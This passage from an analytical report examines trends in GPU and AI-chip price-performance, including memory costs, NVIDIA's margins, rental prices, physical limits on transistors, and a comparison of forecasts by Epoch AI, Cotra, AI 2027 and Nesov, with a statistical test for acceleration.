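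The processor dies, which do all the arithmetic, account for only a seventh of the B200's production cost, so if Moore's law halved their cost, the chip would be 7 per cent cheaper to make. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending across the main AI chips rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025. The chips that took most of the world's HBM in 2025 used only about a tenth of its advanced processor wafers, so more processor factories would not have relieved the shortage.

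HBM is made of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and the two compete for the same factory capacity. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* puts the price of DRAM at about $2 a gigabit (an eighth of a gigabyte) in late 2026, up from between 20 and 30 cents. Revenue in the third quarter was 369 per cent higher than a year before, almost entirely because of higher prices. HBM4, the newest generation, was heading towards $4 a gigabit. Epoch AI's figure of $15 a gigabyte for the B200's memory is equivalent to about $1.90 a gigabit.

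Higher memory prices would raise the cost of an H100 more through the ordinary DRAM in its server than through the HBM on the chip. If HBM cost $4 a gigabit, the H100's 80 gigabytes would add about $1,400 to its production cost. An H100 server holds two terabytes of DRAM, which costs about $4,000 at 25 cents a gigabit and $32,000 at $2, a difference of $3,500 for each of the server's eight GPUs. Together, the two increases come to nearly $5,000 per GPU, or about 15 per cent of each GPU's share of SemiAnalysis' server price.

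Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of a planned $190 billion in capital spending to higher component prices, according to Epoch AI. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47 per cent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, while their total capital spending rises by half. If so, their spending on everything else would fall by about 9 per cent in 2027, which is hard to reconcile with their plans to expand.

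Forecasts of DRAM supply conflict. Industry sources cited in Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent over two to three quarters. TrendForce expects shipments to keep growing, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. It also expects prices to rise more and more slowly through 2027 without falling, and HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 a gigabit, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

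### One chip, three trends

The H100's peak FP16 speed without sparsity is 990 teraFLOPS on every date in the next table. Customers rent by the hour, so the natural measure for rent is operations per dollar.

| Price used | Period | Price | FP16 performance per dollar | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production cost | Late 2025 | about $2,600 | 380 gigaFLOPS | – |
| Card | 2023 to 2025 | $30,000 to $26,000 | 33 to 38 gigaFLOPS | up 15% |
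| Card | 2025 to July 2026 | $26,000 to $25,000–$35,000 | 38 to 28–40 gigaFLOPS | down 26% to up 4% |
| One-year rent | October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 an hour | 2.1 to 1.5 billion billion operations | down 28% |

The H100's price-performance measured by card price improved slowly, then levelled off or fell. Measured by rent, it was falling at a rate that would halve it in eleven months. There is no dated series for production cost, but that cost is very unlikely to have fallen much after 2025, while memory prices were rising sharply.

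Rent changes faster than the purchase price because it reflects the scarcity of machines that are already running. Cottier and colleagues' allowances for servers and networking bring the cost of a $26,000 card to $52,400. At $1.70 an hour, an owner who keeps the system fully rented earns that back in 3.5 years, before electricity and staff. At $2.74 an hour, it takes 2.2 years, and the extra rent goes to whoever already owns the hardware.

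A customer can also switch to a newer chip. 世界新聞網's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* reports data from the index company Silicon Data, in which the H100's rent rose from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to nearly $3 in August, and the B200's from just under $5 to about $5.65. The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast in FP16, so the H100 was the better value in January and the B200 in August. A customer who switched got about 20 per cent less speed per dollar in August than in January, compared with 33 per cent less for one who kept renting the H100. But Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites a different index, in which B200 rents had risen 120 per cent since January and H100 rents only 35 per cent. On those figures, switching would have helped little.

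### If margins fell

Without NVIDIA's margin, the H100 card would be ten times cheaper, which is the basis for the claim that scarcity hides faster progress. To see what a lower margin would do to the trend, write price-performance as

P = (1 − m) × F/c,

where m is the gross margin, F is the chip's speed and c is its production cost. If m fell from 90 per cent to 50 per cent, close to AMD's margin in 2023, P would rise fivefold, or by 2.3 doublings. After that, P could grow only as fast as F/c, apart from one more doubling if the margin vanished altogether.

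The transition could easily mislead a forecaster. Suppose F/c doubles every two years and the falling margin contributes its factor of five steadily over five years. Price-performance would then double about every year, and a fitted curve would show growth accelerating. In the sixth year, with the margin no longer falling, the doubling time would return to two years.

However, few AI developers buy only the cards, and the gain shrinks as more of the other costs are included. The next table starts with SemiAnalysis' server figures and adds Cottier and colleagues' allowance for the network. For illustration, the last row assumes another $15,000 per GPU for buildings, cooling and electricity.

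| What the buyer pays for | Cost per GPU | Cost with a 50% margin on the card or server | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | $26,000 | $5,200 | 5-fold |
| Server | $33,750 | $20,000 | 1.7-fold |
| Server and network | $41,500 | $27,800 | 1.5-fold |
| Server, network, buildings and electricity | $56,500 | $42,800 | 1.3-fold |

A 1.7-fold gain equals about a year and a half of progress if price-performance doubles every two years. Further one-time gains are possible if NVIDIA also cuts its margin on network equipment, or if memory makers, who are earning record profits, have to cut theirs.

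NVIDIA's margin also pays for the research behind the next chip. In the year to January 2024, NVIDIA had revenue of $61 billion, spent $17 billion on production and $9 billion on research, and made an operating profit of $33 billion. With the same sales volume and research spending, it could have cut prices by 54 per cent without making a loss, which would have raised price-performance 2.2-fold. A deeper cut would have required spending less on research or other overheads, which could have slowed the growth of F/c. NVIDIA could probably cut prices further today because its sales have grown so much, but Somala puts its overall gross margin at about 73 per cent, so even selling everything at production cost would raise price-performance only 3.7-fold.

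There is little sign that performance per dollar is improving faster when measured by production cost instead of sale price. The B200 delivers about 350 gigaFLOPS in FP16 per dollar of production cost, slightly less than the H100's 380. At $35,000, the middle of the range of reported prices, it gives buyers 64 gigaFLOPS per dollar, nearly twice what the H100 gave them in 2023. On these estimates, buyers' whole gain came from a lower markup, since NVIDIA charged about eleven times the production cost for the H100 and five or six times for the B200.

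That comparison is rough, because the H100's production cost is derived from the H200's, and the B200's includes heavy packaging losses that have since come down. The B200 also has 2.4 times the H100's memory and can calculate in FP4, improvements that FP16 speed doesn't measure. Still, scarcity seems to have made the H100 poor value in 2023, and the measured progress since then partly reflects that high starting price.

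### The rest of the data centre

Besides a server and a network, a chip needs storage, cooling, power delivery, a building and land to run, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists these among the costs that its chip estimates leave out. Competition among chip makers would not make any of these cheaper. The AI boom has made some of them more expensive, and SemiAnalysis reports rising prices for fibre-optic cables, data-centre space and gas turbines.

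Because of these costs, a fall in the chip's price lowers the total cost of ownership (everything the owner pays to buy and run the system) by a smaller percentage. If the chip accounts for half the total, a tenfold fall in its price cuts the total by only 45 per cent.

A card's price-performance doesn't capture all the benefit of a faster chip. Suppose a chip costs $26,000 and its share of everything else costs another $26,000. A new chip that is twice as fast and costs twice as much has the same speed per dollar if only the chip's price is counted. But if it needs no more power, network or floor space than the old one, the total cost rises from $52,000 to $78,000 for twice the speed, a 1.33-fold gain in price-performance. In practice, newer chips draw more power, so the gain is smaller.

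## Forecasts of GPU performance and how they have fared

Forecasting price-performance requires forecasting the market as well as the technology, because a chip's price can change a great deal while its design stays the same. Epoch AI wanted to forecast GPU speed per dollar but found future prices too hard to estimate, so its 2022 study, *Predicting GPU Performance*, forecasts only speed. The study projects that GPUs of the current kind will stop getting faster between 2027 and 2035.

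### Extrapolating to the smallest transistor

The first part of the study relates a GPU's speed to its design, using 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The authors started with 21 features and kept those that tracked speed, changed steadily over time and plausibly caused the gains. The best pair was the number of cores (the chip's arithmetic units) and the process size, a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre) that manufacturers use to name each generation of transistors. With F for FP32 speed in FLOP/s, N for the number of cores and L for the process size, the fitted equation is

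log₁₀ F = 10.07 + 0.92·log₁₀ N − 0.40·log₁₀ L.

Doubling the cores makes a GPU 1.9 times as fast, and halving the process size makes it 1.3 times as fast.

The second part extends both trends into the future. The number of cores had doubled every 2.7 years, and the process size had halved every 4.8 years. Together, these trends imply that speed doubles every 2.4 years, with extra cores accounting for four-fifths of the growth. Smaller transistors made room for most of the extra cores, and larger chips for the rest.

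The authors also tried fitting curves to the two trends on a logarithmic plot and found no real improvement over straight lines. Their data therefore show no slowdown up to 2021. The predicted slowdown comes entirely from two limits they impose on the trends.

One limit is the minimum process size. The authors treat 0.7 nanometres as a hard boundary and put most of the probability between 0.7 and 3 nanometres, with the middle of the distribution at 1.5. The other limit is the minimum number of transistors per core. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by making each one simpler, until simpler cores become slower. The GPU with the fewest transistors per core in the data had 600,000, and the lowest figure among GPUs used for machine learning was about 2.4 million. The authors expect the limit to lie between those figures.

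They ran the projection 1,000 times, each time drawing the limits and the growth rate of the number of cores at random. In each run, speed grows exponentially, then exponentially at a lower rate for a shorter period, and then stays constant. The median year in which transistors stop shrinking is 2030, and the median year in which GPUs stop gaining cores is 2033. The final projected speed is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP32 (100 to 1,000 teraFLOPS).

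These results are for the fastest GPUs. For the median GPU, the same limits produced a higher ceiling of 300 to 5,000 teraFLOPS, reached between 2032 and 2044. This is impossible, since the best GPU cannot have a lower ceiling than a typical one. The authors noticed this and trusted the lower ceiling more, because typical GPUs had been catching up with the best ones and could not do so forever. The projected ceiling therefore depends on which trend one extends, as well as on physics.

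Epoch AI roughly estimates the limit at 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar, assuming that prices stay constant and a GPU lasts three years. But a GPU running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for three years performs about 10²² operations in total, so the calculation seems to have left out the GPU's price. At the RTX 5090's launch price of $1,999, the limit would be about 5 × 10¹⁸ to 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per dollar.

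### Recent GPUs and the predicted ceiling

NVIDIA's RTX 5090 entered the predicted range in January 2025, with 104.8 teraFLOPS. AMD lists 157 teraFLOPS for the MI355X, a data-centre GPU from the same year, although programs reach that speed only if they can pair their FP32 operations. Both GPUs are consistent with the forecast, because the range extends to 1,000 teraFLOPS and the plateau was not expected before 2027.

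Peak GPU speed has so far grown at close to the projected rate. It doubled every 2.8 years from the RTX 3090 in 2020 to the RTX 5090, compared with Epoch AI's projection of 2.7 years for top GPUs. At the projected pace, NVIDIA's fastest gaming card would reach 1,000 teraFLOPS in late 2033. However, the RTX 50 family was still current in November 2026, when that pace implied about 165 teraFLOPS. A year or two without a new generation is normal, so it is too early to call this the plateau.

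The equation has been less accurate than the trend. For a GPU with the RTX 5090's 21,760 cores and 4-nanometre process, it gives 65 teraFLOPS, compared with the actual 105. It leaves out clock speed, which the authors considered less important because it had barely risen for years, although Sun and colleagues had found that GPU clock speeds tripled over a similar period. The RTX 5090 has a higher clock speed still.

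The statistical case for leaving out clock speed is also weak. Only about half the GPUs had a recorded clock speed, so the authors compared models fitted to different sets of GPUs. The model with clock speed explained 94.7 per cent of the variation and the model without it 95.0 per cent. Adding a variable cannot lower that percentage on the same data, so the difference must come from the different sets of GPUs. Still, a 1.6-fold error is small compared with a tenfold range for the ceiling.

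Packages with several dies are a bigger problem for the forecast. A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once, and NVIDIA's Blackwell dies are already close to that maximum. NVIDIA therefore joins two dies into one GPU, and AMD's MI355X has eight smaller compute dies. The authors argued that larger chips would raise the ceiling only modestly. They cited Pollack's rule that a processor's performance grows with the square root of its area, so a chip with ten times the area would be 3.2 times as fast. But the rule describes making a single core more complex. Two identical GPU dies have twice the peak speed of one, so the ceiling per GPU can rise for as long as manufacturers can connect and cool more silicon.

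Adding a second die to a GPU does not improve price-performance much, because the buyer pays for both dies. The authors made the same point about larger chips. A limit on speed per unit of silicon is therefore more useful for forecasting price-performance than a limit on speed per GPU.

Short number formats make the FP32 ceiling less relevant to AI. The study excludes tensor cores, and NVIDIA's B300 already reaches 14,000 teraFLOPS in FP4, 14 times the top of the predicted range. Designers have also put transistors into tensor cores and memory instead of FP32 units. The H100 has about 4.7 million transistors per FP32 unit, far more than the minimum the authors expected designers to approach. If FP32 speed stops growing around 2030, it may be because AI developers no longer want to pay for it.

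### How small and how efficient

The study's ceiling is based on estimates of how small a transistor's parts can get. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one part, the gate, controls whether current flows through a channel. In many modern designs, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around it. Epoch AI collected the first four estimates below, and the magazine Asterisk cites the last.

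| Part of the transistor | Smallest size (nanometres) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any silicon gate | about 0.5 | spacing of the atoms in a silicon crystal |
| Fin width | 0.7 | close to the thinnest fin in a 2020 prototype, a single layer of molecules |
| Insulation around the gate | 1.3 | 0.7 for the barrier and 0.6 for its roughness |
| Gate length | 3 | estimated minimum for silicon circuits |
| Gate length | 4–5 | random heat motion starts to flip the switch |

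The study compares these sizes with process size, which its authors admit "seems to be a made-up term" but found had closely followed the smallest real dimension in the past. However, the nominal process size can shrink faster than the transistors do. If every dimension shrank in proportion, moving from a 4-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one would fit 1.78 times as many transistors into the same area. From Blackwell's process to that of its successor, Rubin, density rises only 1.4-fold, from about 130 million to 180 million transistors per square millimetre. If the nominal size keeps shrinking faster than the transistors, it will reach 1.5 nanometres long before they reach a physical limit, and the study will have forecast the plateau too early. One reader suggested using transistor density instead, which is public for most processes.

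Manufacturing may impose a limit first. Chip makers draw circuits with ultraviolet light, which cannot produce features much smaller than its wavelength. Asterisk reports that Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's technology roadmap, expects to reach the limits of this method around 2029. X-rays have shorter wavelengths, but they scatter electrons and blur the pattern, and so far they have not produced features as small as ultraviolet light has. Stacking transistors in layers could raise density without shrinking them. But the factory still has to make every layer, so a stacked chip could be faster without being cheaper per operation.

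Asterisk also claims, citing a consultancy's estimates, that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen. That would mean one source of price-performance growth ended fifteen years ago. But retail prices suggest that the cost kept falling. AMD's Radeon 7970 of 2012 had 4.3 billion transistors and launched at $549, while its RX 9070 XT of 2025 has 53.9 billion and launched at $599. The newer card has over eleven times as many transistors per dollar. Falling costs elsewhere on the card could hardly explain so large an increase.

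Energy sets a separate limit. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT·ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The H100 draws up to 700 watts to do 990 trillion FP16 operations a second, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, roughly 250 million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

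Real chips cannot get close to that minimum. A switch with an energy barrier E flips by accident with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT) at each opportunity. With a barrier of kT·ln 2, the probability is one half and the switch is useless. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at nearly two billion clock cycles a second, so there are about 1.6 × 10²⁰ opportunities for error every second. Keeping errors below one per second requires a barrier of about 46 kT, 67 times Landauer's minimum. Moving data along the wires takes more energy still, and each operation involves thousands of switches.

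The study left the energy limit set by Landauer's principle out of its model, on the grounds that it gave similar dates to the limits on size. Later work suggests that chips would reach the energy limit later. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu added up the minimum energy for switching, wires and leakage, and estimated that silicon chips could become roughly 200 times as energy-efficient as they were then. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.6 years, as it did for the best supercomputers between 2013 and 2023, chips would reach that limit in about 2043.

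### Cotra's price assumption

The most influential forecast of price-performance itself comes from a 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy, by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years from 2025 until a dollar bought 10²⁴ operations. Starting from her figure for 2025, price-performance would reach that ceiling in about 2078, so she forecast steady exponential growth for about half a century.

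Hadshar (2023) sets out Cotra's reasons for her forecast in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra thought recent progress was a better guide than the older, faster trend. But she was reluctant to extend the slower trend for many decades, because the faster one had lasted much longer and continued through several changes of hardware. She expected a one-time gain from chips designed for AI, and later gains from technologies such as optical computing. She called her hardware forecasts the estimates in her report "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had not read the industry's own forecasts or interviewed any hardware experts.

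Hadshar compares Cotra's figures with those given in a 2022 tournament by superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The next table adds two estimates of how much computation a dollar actually bought, assuming that programs reach half of peak FP16 speed. One is for an H100 rented at $1.70 an hour. The other is for a GB200, and Nesov (2025) estimates in *Slowdown After 2028* that a complete system costs about $55,000 per GPU. The table spreads that cost over three years and excludes electricity.

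| Estimate | Year it applies to | Operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Cotra, revised in 2022 | 2025 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | 2024 | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| H100, rented (in 2020 dollars) | October 2025 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| GB200, bought (in 2020 dollars) | 2025 | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ |

Cotra's first figure was too low by a factor of 3 to 7, and her revised figure was too high by a factor of 1.4 to 3. She revised the figure to correct its inputs, not because progress had been faster than she expected. She had based the first figure on the V100, an NVIDIA chip that a better one had already replaced, and on public rental rates that large companies did not pay. She had also assumed that programs would reach a third of peak speed, and she raised this to a half. These corrections multiplied her figure by 9.5, as much as eight years of progress at the growth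 rate she assumed.

Hadshar judged in 2023 that Cotra's revised figure was bound to be more accurate than the superforecasters' median. That is true for the GB200, but the median is closer for the rented H100. The comparison is loose because the superforecasters were predicting the retail price of a widely used processor. Some also used old data and predicted 2024 prices higher than those of 2022.

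Since 2023, price-performance has grown faster than either forecast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gives 49 per cent a year for AI chips, a doubling time of 1.7 years. Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years is equivalent to growth of 32 per cent a year, and the superforecasters' implied doubling time of 4.1 years is equivalent to 18 per cent. But both forecasts are averages over decades, so three years of data spanning one change of chip generation can't refute them. From 2025 to 2050, price-performance would rise about 1,000-fold at Cotra's rate and about 70-fold at the superforecasters'.

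Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's report, calls her price forecast "pretty close". It attributes most of the error in her AI timeline to algorithms, which improved by about 200 per cent a year, not the 30 per cent she had assumed. Her hardware assumption has therefore held up better than her assumption about algorithms, though the review assesses its growth rate rather than its starting level.

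Forecasting platforms have had trouble even with short horizons. Metaculus' *What will be the lowest tabulated cost of a teraflop* (2018) asked for the lowest cost in 2018. The median forecast from 47 forecasters was 26.5, apparently in dollars, which is 3 per cent below the last price then listed in Wikipedia's table. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous". Any such question is ambiguous if it doesn't specify the number format, because the computer in Wikipedia's table cost $27 per teraFLOPS in FP16 and $54 in FP32.

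### The AI 2027 hardware forecast

The AI 2027 hardware forecast, from April 2025, projects that chip efficiency, or speed per unit of chip area, will keep growing 1.35-fold a year. It also forecasts the total cost of ownership for as much computing power as one H100 provides. The next table compares the yearly change in that cost with the yearly averages of Epoch AI's sales-weighted series.

| Year | Forecast cost per H100 of computing power | Implied gain over previous year | Gain in Epoch AI's series |
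|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $50,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | $40,000 | 1.25-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 2025 | $25,000 | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 2026 | $20,000 | 1.25-fold | – |
| 2027 | $15,000 | 1.33-fold | – |

Only 2025 tests the forecast, because 2023 and 2024 had already ended when it was made. The forecast correctly predicted an unusually large gain in 2025 but slightly underestimated its size. The two measures differ because Epoch AI's series covers only chips. Nesov's figure for complete GB200 systems works out to $22,000 per H100 of computing power, a little better than the forecast for 2025. The forecast for 2026 will be harder to meet because memory and server prices have risen sharply.

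AI 2027's forecast for individual chips looks too high. AI 2027 predicted that NVIDIA's Rubin would reach 6,000 teraFLOPS in FP16, 2.4 times the speed of the B200, and attributed a factor of 1.7 to the move to a 3-nanometre process. That factor is close to what one would infer from the process names, but well above the 1.4-fold gain in transistor density. After NVIDIA announced Rubin's design in 2025, another forecaster estimated that its 16-bit speed would be twice the B200's, based on 1.4 times as many transistors and perhaps 1.4 times the clock speed. Rubin would then reach about 5,000 teraFLOPS, which would make AI 2027's forecast 20 per cent too high.

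### The dispute over the years after 2028

Longer-term forecasts depend on what happens when AI spending grows more slowly. Nesov calculates that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, while their cost grew 2.35-fold. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI is enormously profitable by then. Once budgets stop growing, computing power can grow only as fast as price-performance, which he puts at 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth in computing power between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years.

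Nesov takes a price-performance growth rate of 1.4-fold a year from an Epoch AI trend and checks it against the cost of complete systems. An H100 system cost about $45,000 per GPU, and a GB200 system costs $55,000 per GPU for 2.5 times the speed. If the systems are two years apart, price-performance grew 1.42-fold a year. The rate would be 1.6-fold if the gap were eighteen months and 1.27-fold if it were three years.

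In the discussion that followed, one forecaster reached almost the same number by a different route, for a world in which AI has not yet matched human abilities by 2045. He split price-performance into speed per unit of chip area and chip area per dollar:

FLOP/s per dollar = (FLOP/s per mm²) × (mm² per dollar).

Speed per unit of area had grown 1.35-fold a year, about 1.25-fold from denser transistors and 1.1-fold from better chip design. He expected density gains to slow to between 1.1- and 1.2-fold a year, with occasional jumps from new ways of making chips, and forecast 1.25-fold annual growth in speed per area. For area per dollar, he assumed a one-time fourfold gain as NVIDIA's margin fell, and that manufacturing would get 5 per cent cheaper each year. Together these average about 1.1-fold a year over twenty years. Multiplying the two growth rates gives an increase in speed per dollar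 of roughly 1.4-fold a year.

If the factor of four arrived within five years, price-performance would grow about 1.7-fold a year during that time and 1.3-fold a year afterwards. Another commenter also expected unusually fast gains before 2030, as margins fall and earlier research on AI chips produces results. The factor of four applies only to the chip, though. Nesov estimated that margins make up at most 60 per cent of the cost of a whole system, so removing them would cut his 22 years by less than three.

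The main objection to both forecasts is that density improvements depend on research, which chip makers fund from chip sales and have had to spend more and more on to keep up the pace. If spending on AI chips levels off, research spending will probably level off too, and one participant thought that hardware gains might then fall almost to zero. Someone replying to the density estimate raised the same objection, but allowed that phones and other products might fund enough research to keep transistors improving. Nesov replied that chip research takes years to reach products, so the spending boom of the 2020s could still be improving chips in the 2030s. He also said he was using 1.4-fold as an anchor, without claiming to know what would sustain it.

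A simple model shows how much the objection matters. Suppose that price-performance P grows at a rate proportional to research spending R, but that each gain makes the next one harder:

(1/P)·dP/dt = k·R/P^β.

If R grows at a steady rate r, P settles into exponential growth at the rate r/β. If R then becomes constant, the doubling time increases linearly, as T(t) = T₀·(1 + r·t), where t is the number of years since research spending stopped growing. The next table assumes initial growth of 1.4-fold a year and research spending that levels off in 2028. The values of r, 7 and 20 per cent, are illustrative because nobody in the discussion gave a figure.

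| Earlier growth in research spending | Doubling time in 2028 | Doubling time in 2045 | Gain from 2028 to 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% a year | 2.1 years | 4.5 years | 43-fold |
| 20% a year | 2.1 years | 9.1 years | 12-fold |
| Nesov's assumption of constant growth | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 305-fold |

Under these assumptions, gains shrink year after year once research spending levels off, though they do not fall to zero. The objection is serious even in this milder form, because it predicts continuous slowing even without a physical ceiling. The lag that Nesov describes would only postpone the slowing.

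### AI-assisted chip design

AI could weaken the link between research spending and progress by doing some of the research itself. If better chips lead to better AI, and better AI designs better chips, growth could accelerate, much as in Kurzweil's model. Forecasters who expect rapid AI progress have so far predicted only a small effect on hardware. AI 2027 assumes that leading companies will automate the design of specialised chips in 2027, and that this will raise the efficiency of the average chip that year from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's. At the usual growth of 1.35-fold a year, the difference equals about three and a half months of progress. The forecast expects a small effect because chip improvements are getting harder to find and companies will use most of their automated researchers for other work.

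The direct evidence from 2025 is also modest. In May, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had found unnecessary bits in a circuit for multiplying matrices, and that Google would remove them in a future TPU. Engineers had already optimised that circuit heavily, so the discovery is a real contribution to chip design. But it is one change to one circuit, and Google did not say how much cheaper or faster it would make the chip.

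AI 2027 predicted a wave of specialised inference chips, and OpenAI's Jalapeño is one of them. The chip's 2026 test results are weak evidence for automated design, because a benchmark of the finished chip doesn't show how much of the work was done by AI rather than engineers. OpenAI had also recruited designers of Google's TPUs, whose experience could explain good results from a company new to chip design.

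Better design tools would speed up only part of the trend. In the breakdown above, design contributed 1.1-fold a year and transistor density 1.25-fold. If AI doubled the pace of design improvements, their contribution would rise to 1.21-fold a year, and the doubling time of speed per unit of area would fall from 2.2 years to 1.7. This would be a one-time shift to a faster exponential. For the doubling time to keep shrinking, AI's contribution would have to keep growing and eventually speed up density as well. Denser transistors require new materials, lithography machines and factories, and engineers have to test them physically. A new design also takes years to become a product, so AI assistance that began in 2025 or 2026 would hardly affect price-performance before 2028.

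## How the cases compare, and whether data can tell the curves apart

Every forecast of price-performance starts from a measured doubling time, and the measurements range from under one year to nearly five. The table lists the main ones. Speeds are peak speeds except where marked Linpack.

| Case | Period | Numerator | Denominator | Number format | Selection rule | Doubling time | Apparent shape |
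|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Century-long plot | 1900–2023 | Calculations per second | Price of a computer or card, constant dollars | Mixed | Famous machines, plus one card | 4.1 years, falling to 0.9 | Hyperexponential |
| Nordhaus's rates by decade | 1945–2006 | Computing power relative to a person | Cost of buying and running a machine, constant dollars | Mixed | Devices with usable data | Between 0.9 and 3.2 years | Uneven, with two jumps |
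| Wikipedia's table | 1997–2025 | Measured and peak speeds | Whole computers, later bare cards | Mixed | Editors' choice of the cheapest | 0.75 years, later 2.1 | Slowing |
| Same table, one format | 2000–2025 | Peak speed | Same | FP32 | Five of its machines | 1.2 years until 2012, then 3.2 | One step down |
| TOP500, combined speed | 1993–2026 | Linpack speed | None | FP64 | The 500 fastest machines submitted | 1.1 years, then 2.1 from 2013 | One step down |
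| US government supercomputers | 2012–2024 | Linpack speed | Contract price | FP64 | Four machines | 3.0 years | Too few points |
| AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | Peak speed | Estimated hardware cost | 16-bit | Ten fastest at each date | 2.3 years | Fitted straight line |
| Retail cards | 2006–2021 | Peak speed | Launch price | FP32 | All 470 cards | 2.46 years | Fitted straight line |
| Retail cards, frontier | 2006–2021 | Peak speed | Launch price | FP32 | Best value in each month | 2.95 years | Fitted straight line |
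| Retail cards, recent | 2017–2025 | Peak speed | Launch price, constant dollars | FP32 | Best value at each end | 4.7 years | Slower, from two points |
| NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | Peak speed | Launch price | FP32, then FP16 | 68 GPUs with known prices | 2.0 years | Fitted straight line |
| AI chips bought | 2023–2025 | Peak speed times bits | Purchase price, constant dollars | Adjusted for bits | Sales-weighted average | 1.7 years | Flat, then steep |
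| One H100, rented | October 2025–March 2026 | Peak speed | Hourly rent | FP16 | One chip | Halves in 11 months | Falling |

### What a like-for-like comparison settles

Differences in number format explain much of the disagreement. The two-year doubling time for NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs becomes 3.2 years without the one-time gains from FP16 and tensor cores, close to the 2.95 years for the best-value retail cards. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years for data-centre GPUs, almost exactly what Epoch AI found for all retail cards. So there is little sign that data-centre GPUs improved faster than gaming cards when both are measured in the same number format. The 1.7-year doubling time for AI chips bought since 2023 becomes about 2.1 years if the newest chip is scored in FP8 instead of FP4.

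Dividing by price removes another apparent conflict. AI supercomputers doubled in speed every nine months and the TOP500 every two years, but most of that difference came from spending. The doubling times for performance per dollar are much closer: 2.3 years for AI supercomputers and 3.0 years for the four government machines.

The confidence intervals also agree better than the headline figures. The interval is 1.4 to 2.3 years for the chips in Epoch AI's sales-weighted series, 2.0 to 2.7 years for AI supercomputers and 2.2 to 2.7 years for all retail cards. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat two growth rates as different when their intervals do not overlap. By that rule, these three rates do not differ, although overlapping intervals do not prove that the rates are equal.

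The doubling time of 0.93 years in *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* lies outside all three intervals, and no multi-year GPU trend in the table is that fast, whichever format or price is used. Retail FP32 price-performance has also grown much more slowly since 2017 than the price-performance of AI chips in short formats. That difference is real, and a buyer whose program needs FP32 sees slower improvement than one who trains neural networks.

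The third disagreement is about the shape of the slowdown. Data on FP32 machines and the TOP500 suggest that growth slowed once, around 2012 or 2013, while recent retail figures suggest that it has slowed further. Only small changes in slope separate growth that is still slowing from growth that has settled at a lower rate, and the data measure those changes poorly.

### Testing for a bend

A simple test for acceleration or slowing adds a squared term to the usual straight-line fit. Let y be the base-2 logarithm of price-performance, so that y rises by 1 with each doubling, and fit

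y = a + bt + ct²,

where t is time in years. The growth rate at time t is b + 2ct doublings a year. If c is positive, growth is speeding up, and if c is negative, it is slowing. Over a record of L years, the growth rate changes by 2cL.

Suppose that the record has n points, spread evenly over the L years, and that each misses the true curve by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of σ doublings. The standard error of c is then

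σ·√(180/n)/L².

Extending the record over more years helps much more than adding points within the same years. Doubling the number of years with the same number of points cuts the standard error to a quarter, while doubling the number of points over the same years cuts it by only 30 per cent.

The frontier series for retail cards has 57 points over 15 years. If σ = 1, meaning that a typical card offers half or twice the value the curve gives for its date, the standard error of c is 0.0079. The change in the growth rate over the 15 years then has a standard error of 0.24 doublings a year and a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.46, while the growth rate itself averaged only 0.34 doublings a year. The value of σ is illustrative, though Epoch AI's interval for the frontier growth rate implies about 0.9 under the same assumptions.

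Even if the test found no bend, growth could have slowed from 0.57 doublings a year to 0.11, stretching the doubling time from under two years to about nine. It could equally have sped up by the same amount. Using all 470 cards reduces the uncertainty less than their number suggests, because ordinary cards vary more in value than the best ones. Epoch AI's interval for the full set implies a σ of about 1.9, which leaves the change uncertain by ±0.31 doublings a year.

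The acceleration in Kurzweil's equation is far too small to detect in such a record. His growth rate rises by 1.2 per cent a year, so after 15 years the frontier's growth rate would be only 0.06 doublings a year higher. With σ = 1, detecting that increase would take more than 3,000 frontier cards in the same 15 years, or about 33 years of data if new frontier cards arrived as often as before.

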